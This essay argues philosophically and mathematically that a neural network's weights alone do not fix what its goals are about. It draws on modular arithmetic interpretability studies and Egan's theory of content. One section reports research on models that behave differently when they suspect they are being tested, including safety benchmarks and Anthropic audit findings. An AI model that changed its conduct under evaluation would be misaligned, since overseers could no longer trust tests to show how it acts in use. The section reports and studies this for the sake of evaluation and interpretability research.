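# Whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights without interpreting its inputs

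## The argument that weights alone do not say what a network aims at

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well at some task. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but no programmer chose them or documented what they do. Researchers can sometimes work out from the weights which calculation a network carries out and describe it in purely mathematical terms. It is a separate question whether they could identify a network's goal in the same way. A goal is about something, such as a coin in a video game, a user's approval or the state of a server, and according to one argument, the weights alone do not determine what that something is.

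### Weights, activations and circuits

A network's weights, or parameters, are its stored numbers, which stay fixed after training. The network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are its activations, which change with the input. For example, a single artificial neuron with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ computes *a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*), where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are weights and *a* is an activation.

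A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights include a table, called the embedding, with one row of numbers for each token. The model looks up the rows for the tokens in its input and passes them to the next layer. The output layer turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The list that matches each row to its token is in a separate file, not in the weights.

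Researchers look for circuits within a network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, describes these as groups of components that closely reproduce the whole model's performance on a narrow task. Its example of a mechanism involves attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Given the sequence ABABA, certain heads locate a previous A and, together with other heads, the token that followed it, so the model can predict B.

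Reverse-engineering a network means recovering a readable description of what it computes, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the ambition as a complete specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Chris Olah's essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares the weights to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory.

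Researchers might start from the weights because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can try them all, whereas the weights are a finite description of what the network does with every one of them. A weight-derived account is a description of the network's computation that researchers obtain from its parameters, without running it on inputs. The best-known case in which they have come close to one is small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face.

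Olah cautioned that a line of code such as *y* = *x* + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what *x* and *y* are, and that reverse engineers generally have no variable names to go by. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones, so in Olah's view one can understand a weight only by understanding the activations it connects. He also held that *x* and *y* ultimately get their meaning from how other operations in the program use them, which leaves open the possibility that a complete enough account of the network's internals could supply the missing names.

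### What a goal is about

An internal state is a pattern of activation inside a network, such as one neuron's value or a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of many neurons' values). Some internal states stand for something. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how four disciplines talk about representation, starts from the idea of a state inside an agent that has meaning or stands in for something. That something can be part of the environment, another internal state, or a thing that does not exist, such as a unicorn.

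Philosophers distinguish a state's content, which is what the state is about, from its vehicle, which is the state itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that AI researchers often use "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes what that direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An engineer can describe a vehicle precisely without mentioning its content.

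Goals have content too. A goal's content is the object or state of affairs that would satisfy it, but having the goal is different from merely representing that content. A household thermostat, which Chalmers (2025) offers as a very simple case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows the difference. When the room is at 60 degrees and the dial is at 70, the thermostat represents the temperature as 60 and aims for it to be 70. If someone turns the dial down to 60, both states have the same content, that the room is at 60 degrees, but one is still a reading and the other a target. The reading is supposed to match the room's temperature, whereas the furnace changes the room's temperature to match the target.

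Philosophers call this a difference of attitude. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott describes a common view that a theory of attitudes has two parts, usually handled separately. One explains how an inner representation gets its content, and the other explains what puts it in the "belief box" or the "desire box". Which box a representation is in can matter a great deal in an AI system. Chalmers contrasts a system that believes a war has broken out with one that has the war as its goal.

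Chalmers also suggests that the attitudes active in a network at a given moment would be in its activations, and that standing attitudes, like the beliefs a person keeps while asleep, would be in its weights. Someone can therefore accept that a network stores a goal in its weights while doubting that the weights show what the goal is about.

### The argument in steps

1. A weight-derived account gives the formal structure that a network computes, and it stays true under relabelling.
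2. To attribute a goal is to name an object or state of affairs that would satisfy it.
3. The same weights can serve in two systems whose states are about different objects.
4. Finding out what an internal state responds to shows which object the state is about.

Conclusion: anyone who attributes goal content to a network needs evidence of what its internal states respond to.

For example, a simple thermostat could use a single neuron that takes a sensor reading *r* and a set value *s* and computes *h* = max(0, *s* − *r*), where *h* controls the heating. The weights are +1 on *s* and −1 on *r*. When *s* is 70, the output is 10 if *r* is 60 and zero once *r* reaches 70. An engineer could get this formula from the weights without switching the device on.

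An identical neuron could be wired to a water tank, where *r* is the depth in centimetres, *s* is the depth the owner wants, and *h* opens a valve that lets water in. The weights and every numerical step are the same as before. The two devices differ in their encoding, the rule that assigns an object, token or measurement to each input or output position. A relabelling is a consistent change of the encoding that leaves the weights and arithmetic unchanged. By the first premise, no relabelling can make a weight-derived account false. The attention heads that complete ABABA are similar, since the description of what they do is the same whichever tokens A and B are.

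The second premise introduces the warm room and the full tank. It is true of both devices that they work to bring *r* up to *s*, but this does not specify what outcome would achieve either device's goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) raise a related difficulty about reinforcement learning, where designers specify an agent's goal by attaching a number, the reward, to each possible experience. They ask what a reward of 7 means, and answer that rewards get their meaning from preferences among ways of behaving, since quite different numbers can express the same ordering. Under the second premise, identifying a goal also requires specifying what the preferred behaviour would achieve.

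The hall and the cellar already illustrate the third premise, but that example depends on rewiring. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give an example without rewiring, in which a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They conclude that an agent's internals need not encode its whole goal, and that the environment partly defines the goal.

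The fourth premise describes a familiar laboratory practice. Warming the sensor in the hall raises one *r*, and pouring water into the tank raises the other. Chalmers notes that researchers commonly interpret a unit by asking which features of the world typically cause it to fire, so a unit that fires at cats presumably represents cats. Another approach interprets a state by its downstream effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops a version in which an internal state gets its content from its causal role in a computation, assuming that the inputs and outputs already have content.

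The conclusion is that response evidence is necessary, but the fourth premise is only that it is sufficient. A defender therefore has to add that nothing else would be sufficient, including the pattern of relations among the internal states and accompanying documentation, such as a wiring diagram or the file that pairs rows with words.

### Determination and discovery

The claim that weights alone do not say what a network aims at has two readings. On the determination reading, the weights do not determine the content of the network's goal. Two networks could have identical weights but goals about different things, so no better method of analyzing the weights would identify the goal. On the discovery reading, the weights do determine the content, but we could not find it out from them. Similarly, a very large whole number determines its prime factors even if no one manages to compute them.

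The philosopher David Lewis made the same distinction in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined starting from all the physical facts about a man named Karl and working out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out about Karl in practice. On Elliott's account, the permitted facts cover Karl's surroundings and evolutionary ancestry as well as his physical make-up. Chalmers's version for AI similarly starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, "plus relevant environmental facts". Neither Lewis nor Chalmers set out to derive goals from weights alone.

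Evidence that a network's goal is hard to discover from its weights may not be evidence that the weights leave the goal undetermined. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify a network's task from its raw weights. Neither kind of classifier did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the choice of classifier may be to blame, but they suspect that so many different weight settings can realise a goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. Their result concerns discovery, because a network's weights and architecture together fix its output for every possible input. Whatever sorting rule each network had learned was therefore in the weights, and the classifiers failed to extract it. The two tasks also differed only in how the data points were distributed,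 so the experiment did not test whether weights determine which outside objects those points stand for.

### Three kinds of evidence

An investigator can draw on the weights, on response evidence or on behavioural evidence. Response evidence shows how internal states change when inputs change. The engineer collects it by clipping a meter to *r* and warming the sensor, and a researcher collects it by running a language model on thousands of sentences and recording when one neuron becomes active. Behavioural evidence comes from the outputs or actions a system produces on inputs, as when the engineer only watches whether the furnace lights.

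The field's usual vocabulary does not follow this division. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote a workshop definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal mechanisms, that includes examining both "the weights and activations". Their own narrow definition excludes tests that only pair inputs with outputs. "Looking inside" a network thus covers both weights and responses, while the argument depends on the difference between them. The kinds of evidence also mix in practice. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers often work out what an internal component does by altering it and watching the model's behaviour change, and one can dispute whether response evidence is ultimately behavioural.

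Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that records of inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence about the mechanism in between. They also argue that inspecting a model's parameters will not reveal which capacities it has, and that even a complete mathematical description would not by itself explain what the model does in a particular context. The numbered argument is narrower than this objection about explanation and concerns what a goal is directed at.

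### Checking a system that may recognise a test

Developers check whether an AI system is safe largely by giving it tasks and watching what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, notes that such tests assume conduct under test is a reliable guide to conduct in use. Some evidence casts doubt on that assumption. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, three open-weight models acted unsafely less often in episodes where their written reasoning mentioned a suspicion of being tested. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with the suspicion and 39% of those without it. This is a correlation, and the benchmark found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode the model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, where refusing might be the correct behaviour, but went ahead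 with the hazardous pour anyway.

Models can also do worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared at OpenAI. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Its success rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

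Some developers already examine their models' internals for this reason. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

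An auditor who could read a system's goals from its weights would not have to worry about the system recognising a test, because a network cannot recognise a test unless someone runs it. If the numbered argument is sound, the auditor cannot learn the content of the goals from the weights alone. The auditor has to run the system on inputs, and it may take some of them for a test.

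## What the weights of a modular arithmetic network show

Small networks trained on modular addition offer the fairest test of the argument's first premise, which is about accounts derived from a network's weights. To add two numbers modulo 113, you divide their sum by 113 and keep the remainder, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check a claim about such a network against all of them.

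Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on 30% of these questions. It had an embedding table with 128 numbers for each token, followed by four attention heads and a layer of 512 neurons. It took the three tokens *a*, *b* and "=" as input and produced a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. At first the network answered its training questions perfectly and failed on nearly all the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. A network that had only stored its training answers could not have done this, so the weights contained some general method.

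### How the network adds

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 at the index of that number's embedding row and 0s elsewhere. The input doesn't encode that 7 is close to 8 or smaller than 90, so any order among the numbers has to come from the trained weights.

Nanda and colleagues describe the method in four steps.

1. For a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, the embedding row for *a* contains cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, *a* steps from the start, where each step is *k*/113 of a full turn. The row for *b* gives a point on the same circle.
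2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products by the trigonometric identities for adding angles: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). The result is the point *a* + *b* steps round the circle.
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output weights produce cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). The factors cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) do not depend on the input, so they can sit in the network as fixed weights.
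4. The logit for *c* is the sum of these cosines over several frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here when *c* is the correct remainder. One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is nearly a full turn of 113. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. When the network adds the two cosines, the wrong answer totals about 0.01, while the correct answer totals 2. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five "key frequencies", with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

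### Which findings came from the weights

The table separates the parts of this account that came from the weight matrices from those that came from running the network on every pair of inputs. "Variance explained" is the share of the variation in a quantity that the proposed formula reproduces. The neuron-logit map is the product of the last two weight matrices and shows how much each neuron raises or lowers each answer's score.

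| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The embedding table has appreciable components at only 6 of 56 possible frequencies, 5 of which matter later in the network | Weights |
| The neuron-logit map reduces to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error under 0.55% of the map's size | Weights |
| Each attention head's score for a token comes from a lookup table close to a single wave (92% to 99% of variance explained) | Weights |
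| Along those ten directions, the neurons' activations match cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) (93% to 98% of variance explained) | Runs on all pairs |
| For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency explains over 85% of the variance | Runs on all pairs |
| A weighted sum of five terms cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) explains 95% of the variance in the logits | Runs on all pairs |
| Deleting any key frequency from the logits makes the network's errors much worse, and deleting everything else reduces its loss by 70% | Runs on all pairs |

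The weights showed the beginning and end of the calculation almost directly. The evidence for the middle, where the neurons turn separate waves for *a* and *b* into a wave for *a* + *b*, came mostly from activations. Even the analysis of the neuron-logit map depended a little on running the network, since Nanda and colleagues focused on that map after checking that a path bypassing the neurons barely affected the answers.

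Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, object that this left the neuron layer as a black box, because trying every input shows what the layer does but not how. They studied networks of a closely related design that add modulo 59, and found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a trigonometric curve. From this they derived a limit on the layer's error that holds for every input, without trying the inputs one by one. For the four key frequencies of their main network, the limit was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral. The true error, which they measured by running all the inputs, was only 3% to 5%. Even the hardest part of the network can therefore be described from its weights alone, but so far much less tightly than by running it.

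The gap is smaller in simpler networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with a single layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 23 and found that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights follow a cosine of one frequency. They then proved that the output of such a network has a high peak at the correct sum and lower, false peaks at double each of the two inputs. The proof assumes an idealised version of the trained weights, evenly balanced across frequencies. It also assumes neurons that square their input, whereas the trained neurons used max(0, *x*).

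Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave a formula for weights that let a network add modulo *p* without training. In his network, neuron *k* takes cos(2π*kn*/*p* + *φ*₁) from the first input *n* and cos(2π*km*/*p* + *φ*₂) from the second input *m*, adds them and squares the sum. Squaring produces several waves, including one that depends on *n* + *m*. The outgoing weight for answer *q* is cos(2π*kq*/*p* + *φ*₃). Gromov chooses *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ at random for each neuron and sets *φ*₃ = *φ*₁ + *φ*₂. The random angles then cancel in the one term that peaks at *q* = *n* + *m*. They remain in all the other terms, which nearly average out to zero when there are many neurons. Anyone who has the formula can work out what this network does without running it on any input. Gromov also showed that ordinary training produces weights of much the same form.

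The finding also held when Nanda and colleagues repeated the training from four other random starting points. Each network learned the same method, with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts the weights, for networks that add modulo 31. Every rule under which a network grokked led to the same wave-based algorithm, although the effective number of neurons carrying it ranged from about 154 to 254 out of 256.

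The runs on all pairs add nothing about the network's subject matter that the weights leave out. A researcher who puts a 1 in position 7 and a 1 in position 20 learns how the neurons respond to those positions, but the record of that run stays correct whatever the positions stand for.

### Multiplication and the order of the tokens

Multiplication shows how much the reader of the weights had assumed. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, looked for key frequencies in a transformer that multiplies modulo a prime. Addition had given a few sharp peaks, but multiplication "employs all the frequencies equally". The network appeared to have learned a different and messier method.

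Looking for waves in an embedding table, though, requires ordering its rows, and researchers had used the order of the integers. Multiplication modulo 5, with 0 left out, shows why the order matters. The first four powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and 8 leaves remainder 3, so repeated doubling goes through all four nonzero residues in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. The number 2 is therefore called a generator, and the exponent that yields a residue is its discrete logarithm.

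| Residue | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying powers of 2 means adding their exponents. For instance, 4 × 3 = 12 leaves remainder 2. The logarithms of 4 and 3 are 2 and 3, their sum is 5, and 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, which is the logarithm of 2. The same works for all sixteen products:

| × modulo 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
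| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the left, with the first entry moved to the end. Replacing every residue with its logarithm turns this into the addition table modulo 4.

Suppose that a neuron's weights follow a single wave in this order, with the values 1, 0, −1, 0 for the residues 1, 2, 4, 3. If the residues are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4, the same weights read 1, 0, 0, −1. That sequence is half of (1, 1, −1, −1) plus half of (1, −1, 1, −1), which are waves of two different frequencies and equal strength. Apart from a constant, four positions allow only these two frequencies, so reordering the weights has changed a pattern with a single frequency into one spread evenly across both.

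Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found this effect at full size. He trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply the numbers 1 to 112 modulo 113, and took logarithms with 3 as the generator. He measured how concentrated the embedding table's waves were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread across frequencies and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. It was 0.071 with the tokens in integer order and 0.579 in logarithm order, where there were four key frequencies. Nguyen also measured the activations of the 512 neurons over all pairs of inputs. No neuron had more than 85% of its variation at one frequency in integer order, but 496 did in logarithm order. Both results depended on the order of the tokens, although the Gini coefficient was computed from the weights alone and the neuron count required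 running the network.

The pattern held for ten primes between 59 and 113. It appeared in about 80% of the training runs modulo 113, which began from different random starting points, and it does not explain the rest.

Reordering by the discrete logarithm predates Nguyen's paper. Gromov had no formula for a network that multiplies, but Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* by taking the addition formula and replacing each number with its discrete logarithm and *p* with *p* − 1. Nguyen counts them among those who missed the sparse pattern by analysing multiplication in integer order, but in their paper they reordered the weights of a trained network by the logarithm before looking for waves. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, also had to sort rows and columns by the logarithm before regular diagonal stripes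 appeared in matrices built from the weights of networks that multiply modulo 61. Nguyen extended the method to the transformer, and this gave an explanation of the dense spectrum that Furuta and colleagues had reported.

All of these researchers knew which order to try because they knew that their networks multiplied. Someone without the token list could still recover a suitable order, provided that the same list covers inputs and outputs. The weights determine which output position scores highest for each pair of input positions. Starting from a suitable position and repeatedly combining the result with that same position, one would pass through all 112 positions and return to the start.

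### Renaming the numbers

An addition network also has more than one correct order. In addition modulo a prime *p*, each token *x* can be renamed *ux* modulo *p*, where *u* is any fixed number from 1 to *p* − 1. Every correct sum stays correct because *ua* + *ub* = *u*(*a* + *b*). Modulo 5 with *u* = 2, for example, the tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 become 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 then becomes 2 + 4 = 1, which is correct because 6 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5.

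Renaming the inputs changes the frequencies. A wave cos(2π*kx*/*p*) is the same list of numbers as cos(2π*k*′*y*/*p*), where *y* = *ux* is the new name and *k*′ is *k* divided by *u* in modular arithmetic. Doubling all the names in Nanda and colleagues' network would turn the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. (Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* count as the same.) There are still five frequencies, and the fourth is still three times the first, but the weights alone do not determine that one of them is 14. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this freedom to rename the positions separately for each neuron so that every neuron has frequency 1. They argue that the "clock" algorithm of Nanda and colleagues and a rival called "pizza" are two versions of one more abstract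 algorithm.

Renaming the tokens in a less familiar way turns the addition network into one that multiplies. The number 227 is prime, and 113 of the numbers from 1 to 226 are remainders of squares when divided by 227. The powers of 4 modulo 227 run through all 113 of them. Each token *x* can therefore be renamed 4ˣ modulo 227, so that 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 become 1, 4, 16, 64, 29. The old sum 3 + 1 = 4 becomes the product 64 × 4 = 256, which leaves remainder 29, the new name for 4. Under these names, the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered multiplies squares modulo 227, with the same weights and accuracy.

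### What the token list settles

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the task without favouring addition or multiplication. In this description, the network combines elements of the cyclic group with 113 members. Repeating a single step takes you through every member of such a group and back to the start. The rotations of a regular 113-sided polygon and the hours of a 113-hour clock are both examples. Each key frequency corresponds to one of the basic ways of writing the group's elements as matrices.

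At this level, weights can show whether a network uses a cycle of 113 or a cycle of 112, so no relabelling could turn a network that adds modulo 113 into Nguyen's. They can also show whether a group is cyclic. When Chughtai and colleagues trained a network to combine the 120 rearrangements of five objects, where the order of combination affects the result, they found matrices belonging to that group in the network's embedding tables.

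The first premise holds in this case, but only for a description that leaves out which numbers the tokens stand for. Under every relabelling, the network combines the elements of a cycle of a certain length, using a certain number of waves. The description "this network adds modulo 113" becomes false when the tokens are squares modulo 227, and whether the network's spectrum is dense depends on the order of the rows.

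The difference between adding modulo 4 and multiplying modulo 5 matters to anyone who uses the network, even if one regards them as the same operation under different names. Suppose that positions 1 and 3 are active in a four-position network and the network outputs position 0. Under the list 0, 1, 2, 3, this is the correct sum 1 + 3 = 0 modulo 4. Under the list 1, 2, 4, 3, it is the correct product 2 × 3 = 1 modulo 5. A user with the wrong list would get wrong answers from a network that is working perfectly. Philosophers debate whether mappings of this kind are too easy to construct to mean much, but these two must at least make every result correct.

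In Gromov's formulas, renaming a network's answers only reorders its output weights. For a task such as *F*(*n* + *m*), where *F* is a permutation of the residues, he keeps the first layer and replaces *q* with *F*⁻¹(*q*) in the last. A designer could get the same behavior by leaving the weights in place and reordering the list of answers instead.

Including zero in a multiplication network's vocabulary narrows the range of possible token lists but does not reduce it to one. Nguyen left zero out because zero times anything is zero, and no number behaves that way in addition. If zero is included, the network must output zero's position whenever that position is among the inputs, and Doshi and colleagues' formula uses a separate neuron for this. An analyst who found such a position could conclude that the network does not add modulo 113. But the same weights would also work for addition modulo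 112 with an extra "undefined" token that makes any sum containing it undefined.

Nanda and colleagues chose the right list when they wrote the program that prepares the training data, deciding that position 7 would stand for the number 7. Nguyen made the same kind of decision for the numbers 1 to 112. Someone who lost the list could not recover it by running the network on more inputs, because each input would again be a 1 in some position. They would have to find the file or ask the designers. The example therefore supports the first premise but not the conclusion that response evidence is necessary, because a document can supply what the weights leave open here.

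## Mathematical content and content about the world

A reader can learn from a token list that position 7 in a modular arithmetic network stands for the number 7, but a goal such as collecting coins concerns things other than numbers. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Frances Egan distinguishes mathematical content from content about the world. She discusses theories that treat the brain as a computer, but her distinction applies to any device that computes. Mathematical content consists of the numbers or other mathematical objects that a mechanism's states stand for when someone describes it as computing a function. Worldly content consists of the things outside the mechanism that its states stand for. Egan calls worldly content "cognitive content" when cognitive scientists assign it.

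### An adder, an edge filter and a reaching hand

Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. The device computes addition if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. For example, if one volt stands for one unit, a device that receives 2 volts and then 3 volts and settles at 5 volts has added 2 and 3.

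The mapping has two stages. A "realization function" groups physical states into types, so that 1.98 and 2.01 volts count as the same type, and an "interpretation function" pairs each type with a number. Egan notes that her diagram of the adder resembles Robert Cummins's picture of Tower Bridge in *Interpretational Semantics*. The bridge's lower span runs from button presses on a calculator to its display, the upper span from two numbers to their sum, and the uprights are the interpretation. For an artificial neural network, the file format supplies the first stage because it fixes which bits make up which number.

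Her second example is a filter from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. The filter takes in light intensities across the retina and computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image to remove noise, and the Laplacian part compares each point with its neighbours. Along a single row, the comparison adds the values on either side and subtracts twice the value in the middle. For the blurred row 10, 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 30, it gives 0, 10, 0, −10, 0 at the five inner points. The result changes sign halfway between dark and light. In Marr's theory, the visual system uses these sign changes, called "zero-crossings", to find edges. An artificial unit with weights 1, −2 and 1 on three neighbouring inputs would make the same comparison, and anyone could get the formula from its weights.

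The third example, a model of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise (2005), has three stages:

1. The brain computes the hand's position, in the coordinates of the eye, from the joint angles and signals from the muscles.
2. It subtracts the hand's position from the target's, which gives a difference vector.
3. It converts this vector into changes of joint angle.

If the hand is at (20, 10) and a cup is at (50, 30), in centimetres, the difference vector is (30, 20). Egan points out that a mariner could do the same subtraction. A ship 20 miles east and 10 miles north of its home port has to sail 30 miles east and 20 miles north to reach treasure buried 50 miles east and 30 miles north of the port.

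Egan describes reaching as a process with "the goal of reducing the difference vector to zero". The ship has the same mathematical goal, just as the water tank has the same mathematical goal as the thermostat. But the hand achieves the goal by arriving at the cup, while the ship achieves it by arriving at the treasure.

### Why the mathematical description is environment-neutral

Egan calls the mathematical description "environment neutral" because it stays true wherever the mechanism is. Marr's filter would compute the same function on a planet where light behaved differently, in a brain kept alive in a vat, or as part of an auditory system. In an auditory system, the row of intensities above could be the loudness of a sound at seven successive moments, and the change of sign would mark the point where the sound grows louder. Egan's claim is a general form of the argument's first premise.

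The mathematical description does not explain why the computation is useful. *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (Egan, 2017) illustrates this with Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see the shape of a moving object. According to Ullman, the visual system takes three views of four points and computes the only rigid arrangement that fits them. This works because most objects keep their shape as they move. If objects stretched and sagged, the same computation would often give the wrong shape.

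A full explanation therefore also needs what Egan calls an "ecological component", general facts about the normal environment, including correlations between internal states and outside things. In her view, the mathematics and the ecological component together explain how an organism succeeds. Saying that the filter represents edges adds a "gloss", an informal description that connects the mechanism with the ability the theorist set out to explain. The gloss has to suit that ability and how the organism uses the state, and it also depends on what makes the explanation easy to follow. Egan doubts that any natural relation, such as causation, would pick out one content without these considerations, since a state has many causes, near and far.

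Egan's position falls between two better-known ones. Jerry Fodor held that cognitive science explains behaviour by states whose content is essential to them. Noam Chomsky held that theories in cognitive science assign no content at all and that talk of "representing an edge" is only informal. Egan agrees with Chomsky that such talk is informal, but she argues that the theories do assign mathematical content, because describing a mechanism as computing a function means treating its inputs and outputs as standing for the function's arguments and values.

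### Visua and Twin Visua

Egan's thought experiment about duplicates adapts one that Gabriel Segal published in 1989. Visua is a mechanism that works out the depth of nearby surfaces from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Its states vary with the edges of objects, and the theory of Visua informally describes it as representing edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on another planet, Twin Earth, and computes the same functions by the same algorithms. But light behaves differently there, so Twin Visua's states vary with shadows instead of edges. Tracking shadows helps the creatures of Twin Earth see what is around them, so Twin Visua is a visual mechanism too.

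In Egan's story, the scientist who studies Visua has written a successful textbook, and the publisher wants an edition that will sell on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" would be right for both, so the scientist invents the word "edgedow" to cover edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall. Readers dislike the new vocabulary and need an appendix to get from edgedows back to their original question of how people on Earth see. The publisher drops a plan for an intergalactic edition and commissions a separate interpretation for each planet, to go with a single mathematical theory.

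Egan concludes that the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on the readers' interests, and that a theory written for every possible environment would probably assign nothing like ordinary content. A narrow content depends only on a system's inner make-up, so all exact duplicates share it. "Edgedow" is not narrow, because a further duplicate on a third planet might track something that was neither an edge nor a shadow.

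If the two mechanisms were artificial networks, they would have the same weights and produce the same activations from the same arrays of input numbers. Given that one represents edges and the other shadows, no procedure that takes only the weights could return the right answer for both. This supports the third premise on the determination reading.

The result depends on the assumption that what a state is about is determined by what it tracks in its surroundings and how that helps the organism. Segal defends narrow content and, as Egan acknowledges, would not draw her conclusions. Someone who shares his view can say that the twins' states have the same content and only their surroundings differ. The story is about perception, but it extends easily to goals. A robot that moved towards whatever activated the mechanism most strongly would approach ledges on Earth and shadows on Twin Earth.

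The twins also show that the fourth premise needs more careful wording. An experimenter who fed the same arrays of numbers into both mechanisms would get the same responses from each, and could not tell from them which one tracked shadows. To tell, the experimenter has to know what produces the arrays, or put each mechanism in its own surroundings and move real edges and shadows in front of it. Responses are therefore evidence of content about the world only if the inputs include the things themselves, or if someone already knows how those things become numbers.

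Egan's account supports the argument's first and third premises but not the fourth, which assumes that there is a fact about which object a state is about and that evidence can reveal it. For Egan, evidence about responses establishes correlations, and the choice of which correlated thing to name is partly practical.

### A gate that computes AND or OR

In *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), Oron Shagrir doubts that even the mathematical description is independent of surroundings. The paper describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output, each between 0 and 10 volts. The gate emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. To read it as a logic gate, an engineer has to choose a cut-off and count voltages above it as 1 and those below it as 0.

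| Input voltages | Output voltage | Cut-off at 5 V | Cut-off at 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both under 2.5 | 0–2.5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| One under 2.5, one 2.5–5 | 2.5–5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| One under 2.5, one over 5 | 2.5–5 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Both 2.5–5 | 2.5–5 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
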